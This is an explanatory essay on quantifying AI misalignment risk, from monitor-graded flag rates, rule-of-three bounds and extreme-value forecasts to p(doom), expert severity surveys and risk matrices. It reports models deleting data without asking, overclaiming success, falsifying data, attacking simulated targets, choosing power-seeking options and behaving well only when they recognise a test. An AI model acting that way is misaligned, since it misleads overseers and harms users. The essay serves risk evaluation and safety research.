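OpenAI estimated something close to such a rate for Astra before releasing it. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, which is 0.063% of tasks, or about one in 1,600. Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers acts that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

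Flags at levels 1 and 2, for faults such as claiming more success than the work justified, were far more common. Astra received them on 13.62% of tasks. Its "misalignment rate" on the same work is therefore about 14% or about 0.06%, depending on how severe a fault must be to count.

The 0.063% is much better evidence about everyday work than the 29.2% from AISI's simulation, because its tasks came from everyday work. But another model decides what to flag, and it can miss real cases or flag false ones. OpenAI's engineers are also not typical users, and the company presents the result mainly as a signal about internal use. The simulation was also imperfect. When another model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

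### At least one failure in many uses

A failure that is rare in any single use can be almost certain to happen eventually. Let p be the rate per use and n the number of uses. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

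1 − (1 − p)^n

At Astra's rate of 0.063% per task, the chance of at least one level-3 flag is about 6% over 100 tasks, 47% over 1,000 and 99.8% over 10,000. The table shows the same calculation for rarer failures.

| Rate per use | 1,000 uses | 1 million uses | 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,600 | 47% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

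The right-hand column is the realistic one for a popular model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while tests typically use hundreds or thousands. At that volume, nearly every minor fault will occur at least once, so the reader learns very little from a prediction that it will. The expected number of failures, p × n, is more useful for such faults, while the chance of at least one matters when a single failure would be a disaster.

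People can easily mistake the probability of success over many attempts for the probability of success in one. For example, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% success rate for attackers trying to hijack Astra with hidden instructions, which is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI systems, because millions of users share the same model. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 1% over 1,000 uses. If the uses are independent, at least one failure is practically certain, and there will probably be about ten. But the same average could come from a 1% chance that a faulty update makes all 1,000 uses fail together, if otherwise none fail. The chance of any failure is then only 1%, but a hundred times as many uses would fail as the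 ten expected under independence. If a writer gives only the average rate, readers can't tell whether to expect a few failures regularly or a small chance of very many at once.

### What a clean record rules out

Testers often run a test many times and see no failures, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, n tests in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

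After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 uses would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and a million uses would produce about 3,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests. The bound is the highest rate the tests have not ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower or even zero.

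The rule also shows why a "0%" should be reported with the number of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions that AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests than the newer models. If GPT-5.5 had been run only 50 times, the upper bound would be about 6%, which would hardly distinguish it from Sol at 6.3%.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra for strategic deception illustrate how many runs it can take to find a rare behaviour. On one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, 100 runs would have an 84% chance of showing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that bad data would cause. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its falsification rate is 0.015% for that task with that explanation.

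### Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

Nobody can run a billion tests, so Jones and colleagues looked for a way to estimate rare behaviours from small samples. An ordinary test takes one answer to each request and records whether it was bad. If 1,000 requests produce 1,000 good answers, the tester learns only the rule-of-three bound. But some of those requests may have come much closer than others to producing a bad answer, and that difference can help estimate how often bad answers will occur over many more requests.

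Some researchers estimate, for each request, the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They can give the model the same request many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. It takes less computation to use the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. Most requests have a tiny chance of producing the behaviour, but a few have a much larger one, and those few account for most of the danger when the model is widely used.

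The method then borrows from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs. It converts each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps only the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to requests rarer than any in the sample.

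For the original probabilities, this means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time requests become ten times rarer. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. Then −log p (using natural logarithms) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives a chance of at least 0.6% for the riskiest 0.01% of requests and at least 2% for the riskiest 0.001%. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests would then expect the riskiest of 100,000 to have about a 2% chance of producing a bad answer.

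Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often the instructions would lead the model to choose that option, using only samples in which none had. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

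An error of that size is large for a release decision, since the true rate could easily be one in 10,000 when the forecast is one in 100,000. But the forecast is still far more informative than a row of zeros. The larger doubts concern what the experiments covered. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does with real tools. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the sample size, and a popular model would need far more. The method also assumes that the test requests are typical of those in use. That assumption fails when people find new uses for a model or attackers change their approach.

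### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations also assume that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. This assumption fails if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result, which AISI calls evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a million of them. The rule of three would then give a very low upper bound on the failure rate in tests, but the rate in use could be much higher. Extreme-value extrapolation would extend the same mistake to larger numbers of uses.

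Recognition of tests is already common. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. These percentages may understate how often Astra recognised a test, because they count only the cases where it said so. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised the tests so often and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

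How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence depends on which tests it recognises. If it recognised a random half of 1,000 clean tests and behaved well in those for that reason, the other 500 would still support an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. If it recognised exactly those tests that offered a chance of serious misconduct, the clean record would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it has such a chance and doesn't recognise a test. A tester usually can't tell which is the case.

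The 29.2% could also overstate how likely Astra is to attack real targets, if Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. It often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted real flaws in it. But AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

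Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed cases of four leading models sabotaging safety research. The models could not reliably tell the study's scenarios from real deployment data, so this result is more informative than most findings of zero, though the study still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Evaluation awareness may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute rates. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks where either model's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks.

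### Credences about a single event

Human extinction could happen only once, so no number of tests can produce a rate for it, and any probability given for it has to be a credence. The evidence consists of arguments about how advanced AI would behave, trends in what AI can do and, at best, the forecaster's past record. Some people think this is too little to justify any number, but someone who holds a credence can at least make its structure explicit.

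Most estimates of AI catastrophe depend on a system that does not exist yet. For a given period, and assuming that the catastrophe could not happen without that system:

P(catastrophe) = P(system is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built)

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and still disagree about how likely superintelligence is to be built in that time and how dangerous it would be. One might think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that period if they do. The other might be certain that it will be built and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

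Suppose both people learn that a company has just built superintelligence. If nothing else changes, the person who doubted that it would arrive in time now says 20%, while the other still says 10%. If they learn instead that governments have reliably prevented anyone from building it for ten years, both drop to about zero, but only the person who was certain it would arrive has been badly wrong about AI progress. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade does not separately state how likely he thinks superintelligence is to arrive in that time, so readers cannot tell from it how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be once it existed.

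Spreading a credence over time requires a further assumption about the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means about 1.05% a year, since 1 − (1 − 0.0105)^10 is about 10%. But the total is also about 10% if the hazard is zero for the first five years and about 2.1% a year for the next five.

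With a constant hazard, about half of the risk falls in the first five years, so after five safe years the chance for the remaining five is about 5%. With the delayed hazard, that chance is still 10%, because all of the risk is still ahead. Five safe years are therefore much less reassuring if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

### The dispute over p(doom)

The shorthand p(doom) leaves out most of this information. The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things that it can stand for:

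- the probability that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years
- the same probability within 80–200 years
- the probability that people die soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most tasks
- the probability that they die soon after the arrival of superintelligence

The essay adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no time limit, and that many people include nuclear war and climate change. The probabilities people give for these versions depend on different questions. One person may have a low number because they doubt that language models can lead to AGI, and another because they expect superintelligence to be easy to align. The two will find almost nothing to argue about until they learn that their reasons differ.

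The word "doom" is as unclear as the period. A commenter on the essay imagines a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice means people losing control of their future, and is not particularly worried that everyone will die. Bob thinks people are 95% likely to lose control too, but he considers that an acceptable tradeoff and doesn't count it as doom. They agree almost completely about what will happen, but someone who saw only their numbers would think that one expects disaster and the other doesn't.

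The essay also objects to p(doom) as a way to persuade people. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and attaching one to a claim that already sounds strange makes it easy to dismiss both as made up. People also use the term to signal group membership, so some may choose a number to show which side they are on. A single number also makes the outcome sound beyond anyone's control, like the weather. It does not show whether the speaker means the risk if everyone carries on as now, or the risk after allowing for the precautions people will probably take. Someone who says 5% because they expect governments to step in may be more alarmed about the present course than someone who says 15%.

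Defenders of the term "p(doom)" accept that it is imprecise but reply that it still distinguishes broad positions. Someone who gives 0.1% and someone who gives 50% disagree about whether the danger deserves much attention at all, and they will often want different policies. Asking for a number also gets a more specific answer from people who would otherwise say only that the risk is "high" or that they are "worried", words that could cover anything from 2% to 80%. Defenders see the number as a starting point for discussing the details.

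In another exchange under the essay, one commenter argues that if these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, they are uninformative, because 10% could then mean anything from 1% to 100%. The reply is that the factor should apply to the odds. Odds of 1 to 9, which is 10%, become 1 to 90 or 10 to 9, a range from about 1% to just over 50%. That range is very wide, but it excludes both the view that the risk is negligible and the view that catastrophe is nearly certain.

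A rough credence can carry information, as its defenders say, but only between people who mean the same outcome. Alice and Bob's estimates were 85 points apart, as far as any disagreement p(doom) is supposed to reveal, almost entirely because they defined "doom" differently. A few more words would have prevented this. "I think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 if companies carry on as they are" is still short enough for a social media post, and another person can disagree with it without first guessing what it means.

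## Describing the whole distribution

Two forecasters who give catastrophe the same probability may still disagree widely about how likely less severe harms are over a decade, and a hospital or an insurer would have to prepare differently for each forecast.

The table below sets out two invented severity distributions for the same ten years.

| Level | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | A: this level or worse | B: this level or worse |
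|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Minor | 30% | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Substantial | 18% | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Severe | 7% | 40% | 12% | 45% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A and B both put the chance of catastrophe over the decade at 5%, but A puts the chance of a severe outcome or worse at 12%, while B puts it at 45%. On the five-level harm scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, "severe" begins at about a hundred deaths or $100 million in losses. Asking A and B only about the worst case would miss this disagreement.

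### How to read an exceedance curve

The two right-hand columns show exceedance probabilities, the chances that harm reaches a given level or worse. Plotting these probabilities against severity produces an exceedance curve. Insurers and nuclear engineers have long used such curves, usually measuring severity in money or deaths instead of named levels.

The curve starts at 100%, because the worst failure in every future is at least negligible, and it never rises. Each drop gives the probability of exactly one level. A's curve falls from 12% at "severe" to 5% at "catastrophic", so A gives a 7% probability to a decade whose worst failure is severe but not catastrophic. People can easily misread the 12% as excluding catastrophe and then add the 5% a second time, so the label should always include "or worse".

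Exceedance curves make forecasts easier to compare. B's curve is above A's or level with it at every point, so B's forecast is worse for anyone who prefers less harm to more, however they weigh the levels. Other pairs of curves cross. Suppose a third forecaster, C, gives the five levels probabilities of 50, 30, 10, 1 and 9%. C's chance of a severe outcome or worse is 10%, slightly below A's, but C's chance of catastrophe is nearly twice as high. A company that insures against everyday failures would prefer C's forecast to be true, while someone who worries mainly about extinction would prefer A's.

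A curve with deaths on the horizontal axis also avoids the disagreement about where "catastrophic" begins, because readers can find the probability for whichever threshold they prefer. But somebody has to estimate every point on the curve. Few forecasters could defend one probability for a million deaths and a slightly lower one for ten million, and a smooth line would make their guesses look more precise than they are.

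### What 272 experts forecast

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues collected severity distributions from 272 AI experts in 37 countries, and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading what the others wrote anonymously. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

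The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over the five severity levels. They were asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from that risk "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", as worded in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they had to rate the most severe.

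The experts answered twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short because they feared that a specific budget would mean little even to experts. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

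Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

These are the five risks that the experts considered most severe on average under business as usual, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

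| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These risks have nearly the same average severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by up to nine percentage points. A reader who saw only the averages would think false information is about as dangerous as AI systems that can design weapons.

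### The distribution for misalignment

The study's category for misalignment is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Saeri and colleagues report a 9% chance of catastrophe from it with pragmatic mitigations. This is 8 points lower than under business as usual, where the chance is therefore about 17%. They present the other four levels in graphs, without percentages in the text. Readers can open the full distribution for each risk in MIT's online tool, *AI Priority Risk View*.

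The experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, at about 17% against 12.8%, but false information is among the five most severe risks on average and misalignment isn't. They must therefore have expected milder harm from misalignment than from false information in the futures where neither causes a catastrophe, which means they spread their points for misalignment more towards the two ends of the scale.

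The experts' written comments suggest why. One expected many smaller harms from a growing number of narrow AI systems, each pursuing a goal such as higher profit. This expert therefore gave a less polarised forecast than someone who expects a single superintelligence that would either be aligned or cause a catastrophe. Another expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which is long enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. This expert thought catastrophe "quite likely" under business as usual. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own.

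A single percentage for catastrophe can't convey these experts' disagreement about how misalignment would cause harm, but it can be enough for some decisions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for the public, lists the chance of catastrophe first and says that most established frameworks for governing risk would call a 10% chance over five years "intolerable". A regulator who accepts that standard doesn't need the other four levels to conclude that somebody must act. However, the paper supports its claim about the frameworks with guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams, and engineers know far more about how dams fail than anyone knows about misaligned AI.

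### How far to trust the 17%

The panel was partly self-selected. Saeri and colleagues emailed experts from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 invitations they could trace, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. They warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that asking people only about their own field may add to this effect.

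Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good records. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of the gap must come from the definition of catastrophe, since far fewer events would kill 800 million people than would kill a million or cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues add that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is little reassurance, because 17% and 1.7% are within an order of magnitude of each other, and many people would respond quite differently to those two risks.

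The definition of catastrophe counts a $100 billion loss the same way as human extinction, so the 17% can't be read as a probability of mass death. It may also not refer to a single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the threshold as "an event", but the question was about levels of harm over five years, and its wording leaves open whether losses from many small failures count together. One expert who commented on AI discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the damage below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the damage would reach $100 billion in five years without any single large disaster.

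The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to move the points for that loss down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic". The results don't show how many points ended up in the top level for this reason.

The experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes. Their average forecasts clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on how many points to give catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, than about risks such as cybercrime. The published 95% intervals estimate how far the average might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual answers could lie well outside it.

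Saeri and colleagues warn that finding 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe each does not imply a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, with independent risks, but only 10% if all 18 figures described the same catastrophe. Nobody asked the experts for the combined probability, and some of the categories overlap. For example, "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems, so adding its 21.5% to the 17% for misalignment would count some outcomes twice.

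### Mean and median

The 17% is a mean, and very different sets of answers can have the same mean. If four experts say 5% and one says 65%, the mean is 17%, although nobody gave an answer near it. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. Reporting both numbers at least lets readers see that a minority is much more worried than the rest.

The same problem arises with a single person's estimate. One person might be certain that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, as if it depended on the roll of a ten-sided die. Another might think that alignment will be either easy, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, or hard, with a 19.9% chance, and consider the two equally likely. The mean is 10% for both.

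If they had to decide today, once and for all, whether to allow a new AI system, the difference between them wouldn't matter. Each expects a catastrophe with probability 10%, and the decision should depend on that number and on what is at stake. The spread matters in other situations:

- **They can learn more before deciding.** Suppose a ban is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. The first person would ban the system straight away, because no research could change the answer. The second would pay for research into whether alignment is hard, because there is a 50% chance that the ban is unnecessary.
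- **They face the same risk repeatedly.** Suppose ten companies each build such a system, and the systems fail independently once the difficulty of alignment is settled. The first person's chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. The second person's is 45%, the average of 1% if alignment is easy and 89% if it is hard.
- **They have to stay below a limit.** A regulator who tolerates a risk of up to 15% could accept a certain 10%, but might reject an even chance that the true figure is 19.9%.

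Bates' well-known essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* tries to apply this reasoning to AI. It was an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed. The fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate so low that it would greatly change its plans. Bates, whose background is in health economics, concluded that the true risk of losing control to AGI is more likely than not below 3%, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

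Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six steps have to happen for AI to permanently disempower humanity. For example, misaligned systems have to be much easier to build than aligned ones while still looking attractive to use, and they have to gain enough power to do great damage. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step if the earlier ones happened. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%, more than ten times Bates's best estimate.

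A model with only two steps explains how both numbers can come from the same answers. Say that each step has a probability of either 1% or 99%, that the two values are equally likely, and that one step tells us nothing about the other. Each step then averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% risk. But there are four equally likely worlds:

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
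|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | About 1% |
| 1% | 99% | About 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

In three of the four worlds, the risk is about 1% or less, because one improbable step is enough to keep the risk low. The median risk is about 1%. With six steps instead of two, at least one is more likely to be improbable, so low-risk worlds are even more common.

The mean of the four worlds is still 25%. As long as the uncertainties about the steps are independent, widening them lowers the median without changing the mean. The 1.6% therefore cannot be the ordinary mean of the survey answers. It describes a typical world, and Bates argues that "means are misleading" here. But someone who must make one decision without knowing which world they are in should use the mean, because the one very dangerous world contributes nearly all the risk.

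The result also depends on the structure of the model, as Bates acknowledges. If either step alone were enough to cause a catastrophe, three of the four worlds would have a risk of about 99% or more. If the two steps were correlated so that they were always probable or improbable together, perhaps because both depend on how hard alignment is, half the worlds would have a 98% risk and the mean would rise to 49%.

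The essay is more convincing about what to do next. If most of the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, it is very valuable to find out whether we live in one of them. Bates recommends putting more effort into this question, and in particular into whether alignment will be easy, than into predicting when AGI will arrive. Bates also points out that a pessimist could use the same mathematics to argue that if the risk isn't low, it is probably much higher than people expect. A 1.6% risk is not negligible either. Bates would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that chance of death.

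### Tables and expected harm

For most purposes, a table of the five levels with an "or worse" column is the best way to present a severity distribution. It accounts for the full 100%, fits in a short article and lets readers work out most other summaries. Its main drawback is that estimating all five levels takes work. A forecaster who has thought carefully only about extinction would have to invent the other four numbers, and should either say they are invented or leave them out.

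Expected harm reduces the distribution to one number by multiplying the harm at each level by its probability and adding up the results. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, recommends setting priorities by probability-weighted impact. If a substantial outcome typically causes 10 deaths, a severe one 10,000, a catastrophic one 10 million and the two lower levels none, forecaster A's expected harm is about 500,700 deaths and forecaster B's is about 504,000.

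The two results differ by less than 1%, although B thinks a severe outcome is almost six times as likely as A does. Catastrophe accounts for 500,000 deaths in both totals, which is nearly all of each. If "catastrophic" instead means the death of all 8 billion people, expected harm rises to about 400 million deaths for both forecasters. Expected harm therefore depends almost entirely on the number of deaths assigned to the top level. It can still help funders compare ways of reducing the same risk if they try several values for that level.

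Averaging the level numbers avoids this problem but can hide the chance of the worst outcomes. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the Delphi results, plots each risk by its average level and its probability of substantial harm or worse. The worked example has probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5% for the five levels, which give an average of 2.55 and a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse. A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of anything worse would also average 2.55. The two risks would appear almost side by side on the chart, although only the first could kill a million people.

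This happens because the average treats every step on the scale as equally large. The step from level 1 to level 2 might mean a few more injuries, while the step from level 4 to level 5 might mean millions more deaths. Average levels do separate A (2.07) from B (3.15), which expected deaths hardly did, but neither average is a good substitute for the distribution.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell is coloured, usually on a scale from green for acceptable to red for urgent. Companies and public bodies use matrices widely because people can fill one in during a meeting and understand the result at a glance.

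The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten, because very different risks fall into the same cell. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the worse colour. For example, a matrix might define "unlikely" as below 10% and "medium" severity as 100 to 10,000 deaths. A 9% chance of 9,000 deaths would be unlikely and medium, so it might be green. An 11% chance of 110 deaths would be in the next probability band up and might be yellow, although its expected death toll is about 67 times smaller.

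Cox showed that risk matrices do worst when more severe risks are less probable. In some of those cases, a manager who followed the colours would do worse than one who chose at random. Alignment failures roughly fit this pattern, since minor faults are common and nobody has recorded a catastrophe. Cox recommended keeping matrices but using them with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

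A matrix also usually gives each risk only one cell. Forecaster A could enter misalignment as "negligible, 40%" or "catastrophic, 5%", and either would be accurate. Entering all five levels would solve the problem, but the matrix would then be a less precise version of the table.

### One grade for probability and severity

Astronomers have gone furthest in combining probability and severity into one public number. The Torino scale, which they adopted in 1999, rates an asteroid's danger from 0 to 10, based on the chance that it will hit the Earth within the next century and the energy of the impact. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Each level comes with advice on how much attention the asteroid deserves.

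The scale had a public test in early 2025. In late December 2024, astronomers had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, and found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January, the chance of impact passed 1% and the asteroid reached level 3. Only Apophis, in 2004, had received a higher grade. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February, which returned the asteroid to level 0.

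The scale was partly successful. Level 3 showed the public that the asteroid deserved attention but not alarm, and the grade did not change each time the estimate did. But it also stayed the same when the chance of impact roughly tripled. By the wording of the scale, even a 60% chance of the same impact would have been level 3, since the next grade for local destruction is level 8, which requires the collision to be certain.

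The grade also left out most of the uncertainty about harm, because it is based on the energy of the impact rather than the number of deaths. The possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, so an impact could have killed nobody or devastated a large city. Anyone planning for 2032 would have needed a probability distribution over those sites as well as the 3.1% chance of impact.

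The rise and fall of the estimate also confused people who thought the danger itself was changing. The asteroid's path had not changed. Each new observation narrowed the region through which the asteroid might pass. While the Earth was still inside that region, it took up a growing share of the space, so the probability of impact rose. Once the observations placed the Earth outside the region, the probability fell sharply.

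A similar scale for AI would lack the measurements that made this one work. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and estimate its energy, and they resolved most of their uncertainty about 2024 YR4 within two months. Nobody can yet do the same for the aims of a future AI system. A combined grade for AI could therefore stay the same for years while experts changed their minds about both probability and severity, and the public would have no way of knowing.

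## Whether small failures indicate the chance of large ones

Forecasters have a good deal of evidence about minor alignment failures and none about catastrophic ones. If both belong to the same distribution, counting the minor ones helps to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, as records of ordinary floods help engineers decide how high to build a dam. Otherwise, even a complete ten-year record of unauthorised emails and break-ins would provide almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

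### The argument for continuity

The argument for treating small and large failures as one distribution is that they may have the same causes. An assistant that sends an email without permission and a group of agents that breaks into another company may share a fault, such as a tendency to finish the task by whatever means work. If they do, each small failure is evidence of a fault that could one day cause a large one.

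The next premise is that AI systems gain abilities gradually and that people gradually entrust more to them. An alignment researcher defends this premise in the essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. AI passes the human level in different skills at different times, so no single moment separates ordinary AI from superintelligence. In computer security, for example, a model might first match a top expert, then a top hacking team and later a nation state, with noticeable gaps between them. The researcher therefore expects accidents of growing size long before any AI could kill everyone. These warnings would be absent only if a long series of models hid their real aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

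The last premise is that in other fields, large events are often rarer versions of small ones. In most regions, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above are roughly ten times as common as those of magnitude 6 or above, which are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7 or above. Seismologists can therefore use a few decades of records of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur.

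If alignment failures followed a similar pattern, their exceedance curve would have a smooth tail. Suppose that 100 failures in a decade each cost at least $1 million. The expected number that cost at least x million dollars might then be:

100 × x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a failure that costs ten times as much is ten times as rare, and the chance of one that costs $100 billion is about 0.1% in the decade. If α is 0.5, that chance is about 27%. Even with accurate costs for all 100 failures, an analyst who estimated α at 1 would have a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to a chance of about 1% to 0.01%. The forecast would also be for a failure about 1,000 times as costly as the largest on record, which would typically have cost about $100 million.

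Gradual growth would make this calculation even harder. Earthquakes follow much the same pattern from one decade to the next, but AI systems are becoming more capable and people are using them more. The curve relating the severity of failures to their frequency would shift towards greater harm, so forecasters who relied on failures counted in 2026 would underestimate those of 2030.

### Heinrich's accident triangle

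Workplace safety is a closer precedent than earthquakes, because people have spent decades trying to prevent deaths by preventing minor accidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Herbert Heinrich concluded in 1931 from work with around 1,500 organisations that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them inferred that cutting minor injuries by a fifth would also cut major ones by a fifth.

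Krause reports in *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention* that nonfatal injuries at work in the United States fell by 51% between 1993 and 2007, while fatal ones fell by only 24%. He thinks that only some minor accidents are precursors, meaning events that would probably cause a serious injury if they happened again. Someone who bumps into a desk and someone who falls from a height may both get a small cut, but only the fall could easily have killed them. Krause ran a consultancy that advised companies on safety, so he had something to gain from a new method, but his figures come from official statistics.

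In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors says that he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the ones that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers resisted this conclusion because they believed in the safety triangle. Marriott goes further in *Triangular fallacy* and argues that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents.

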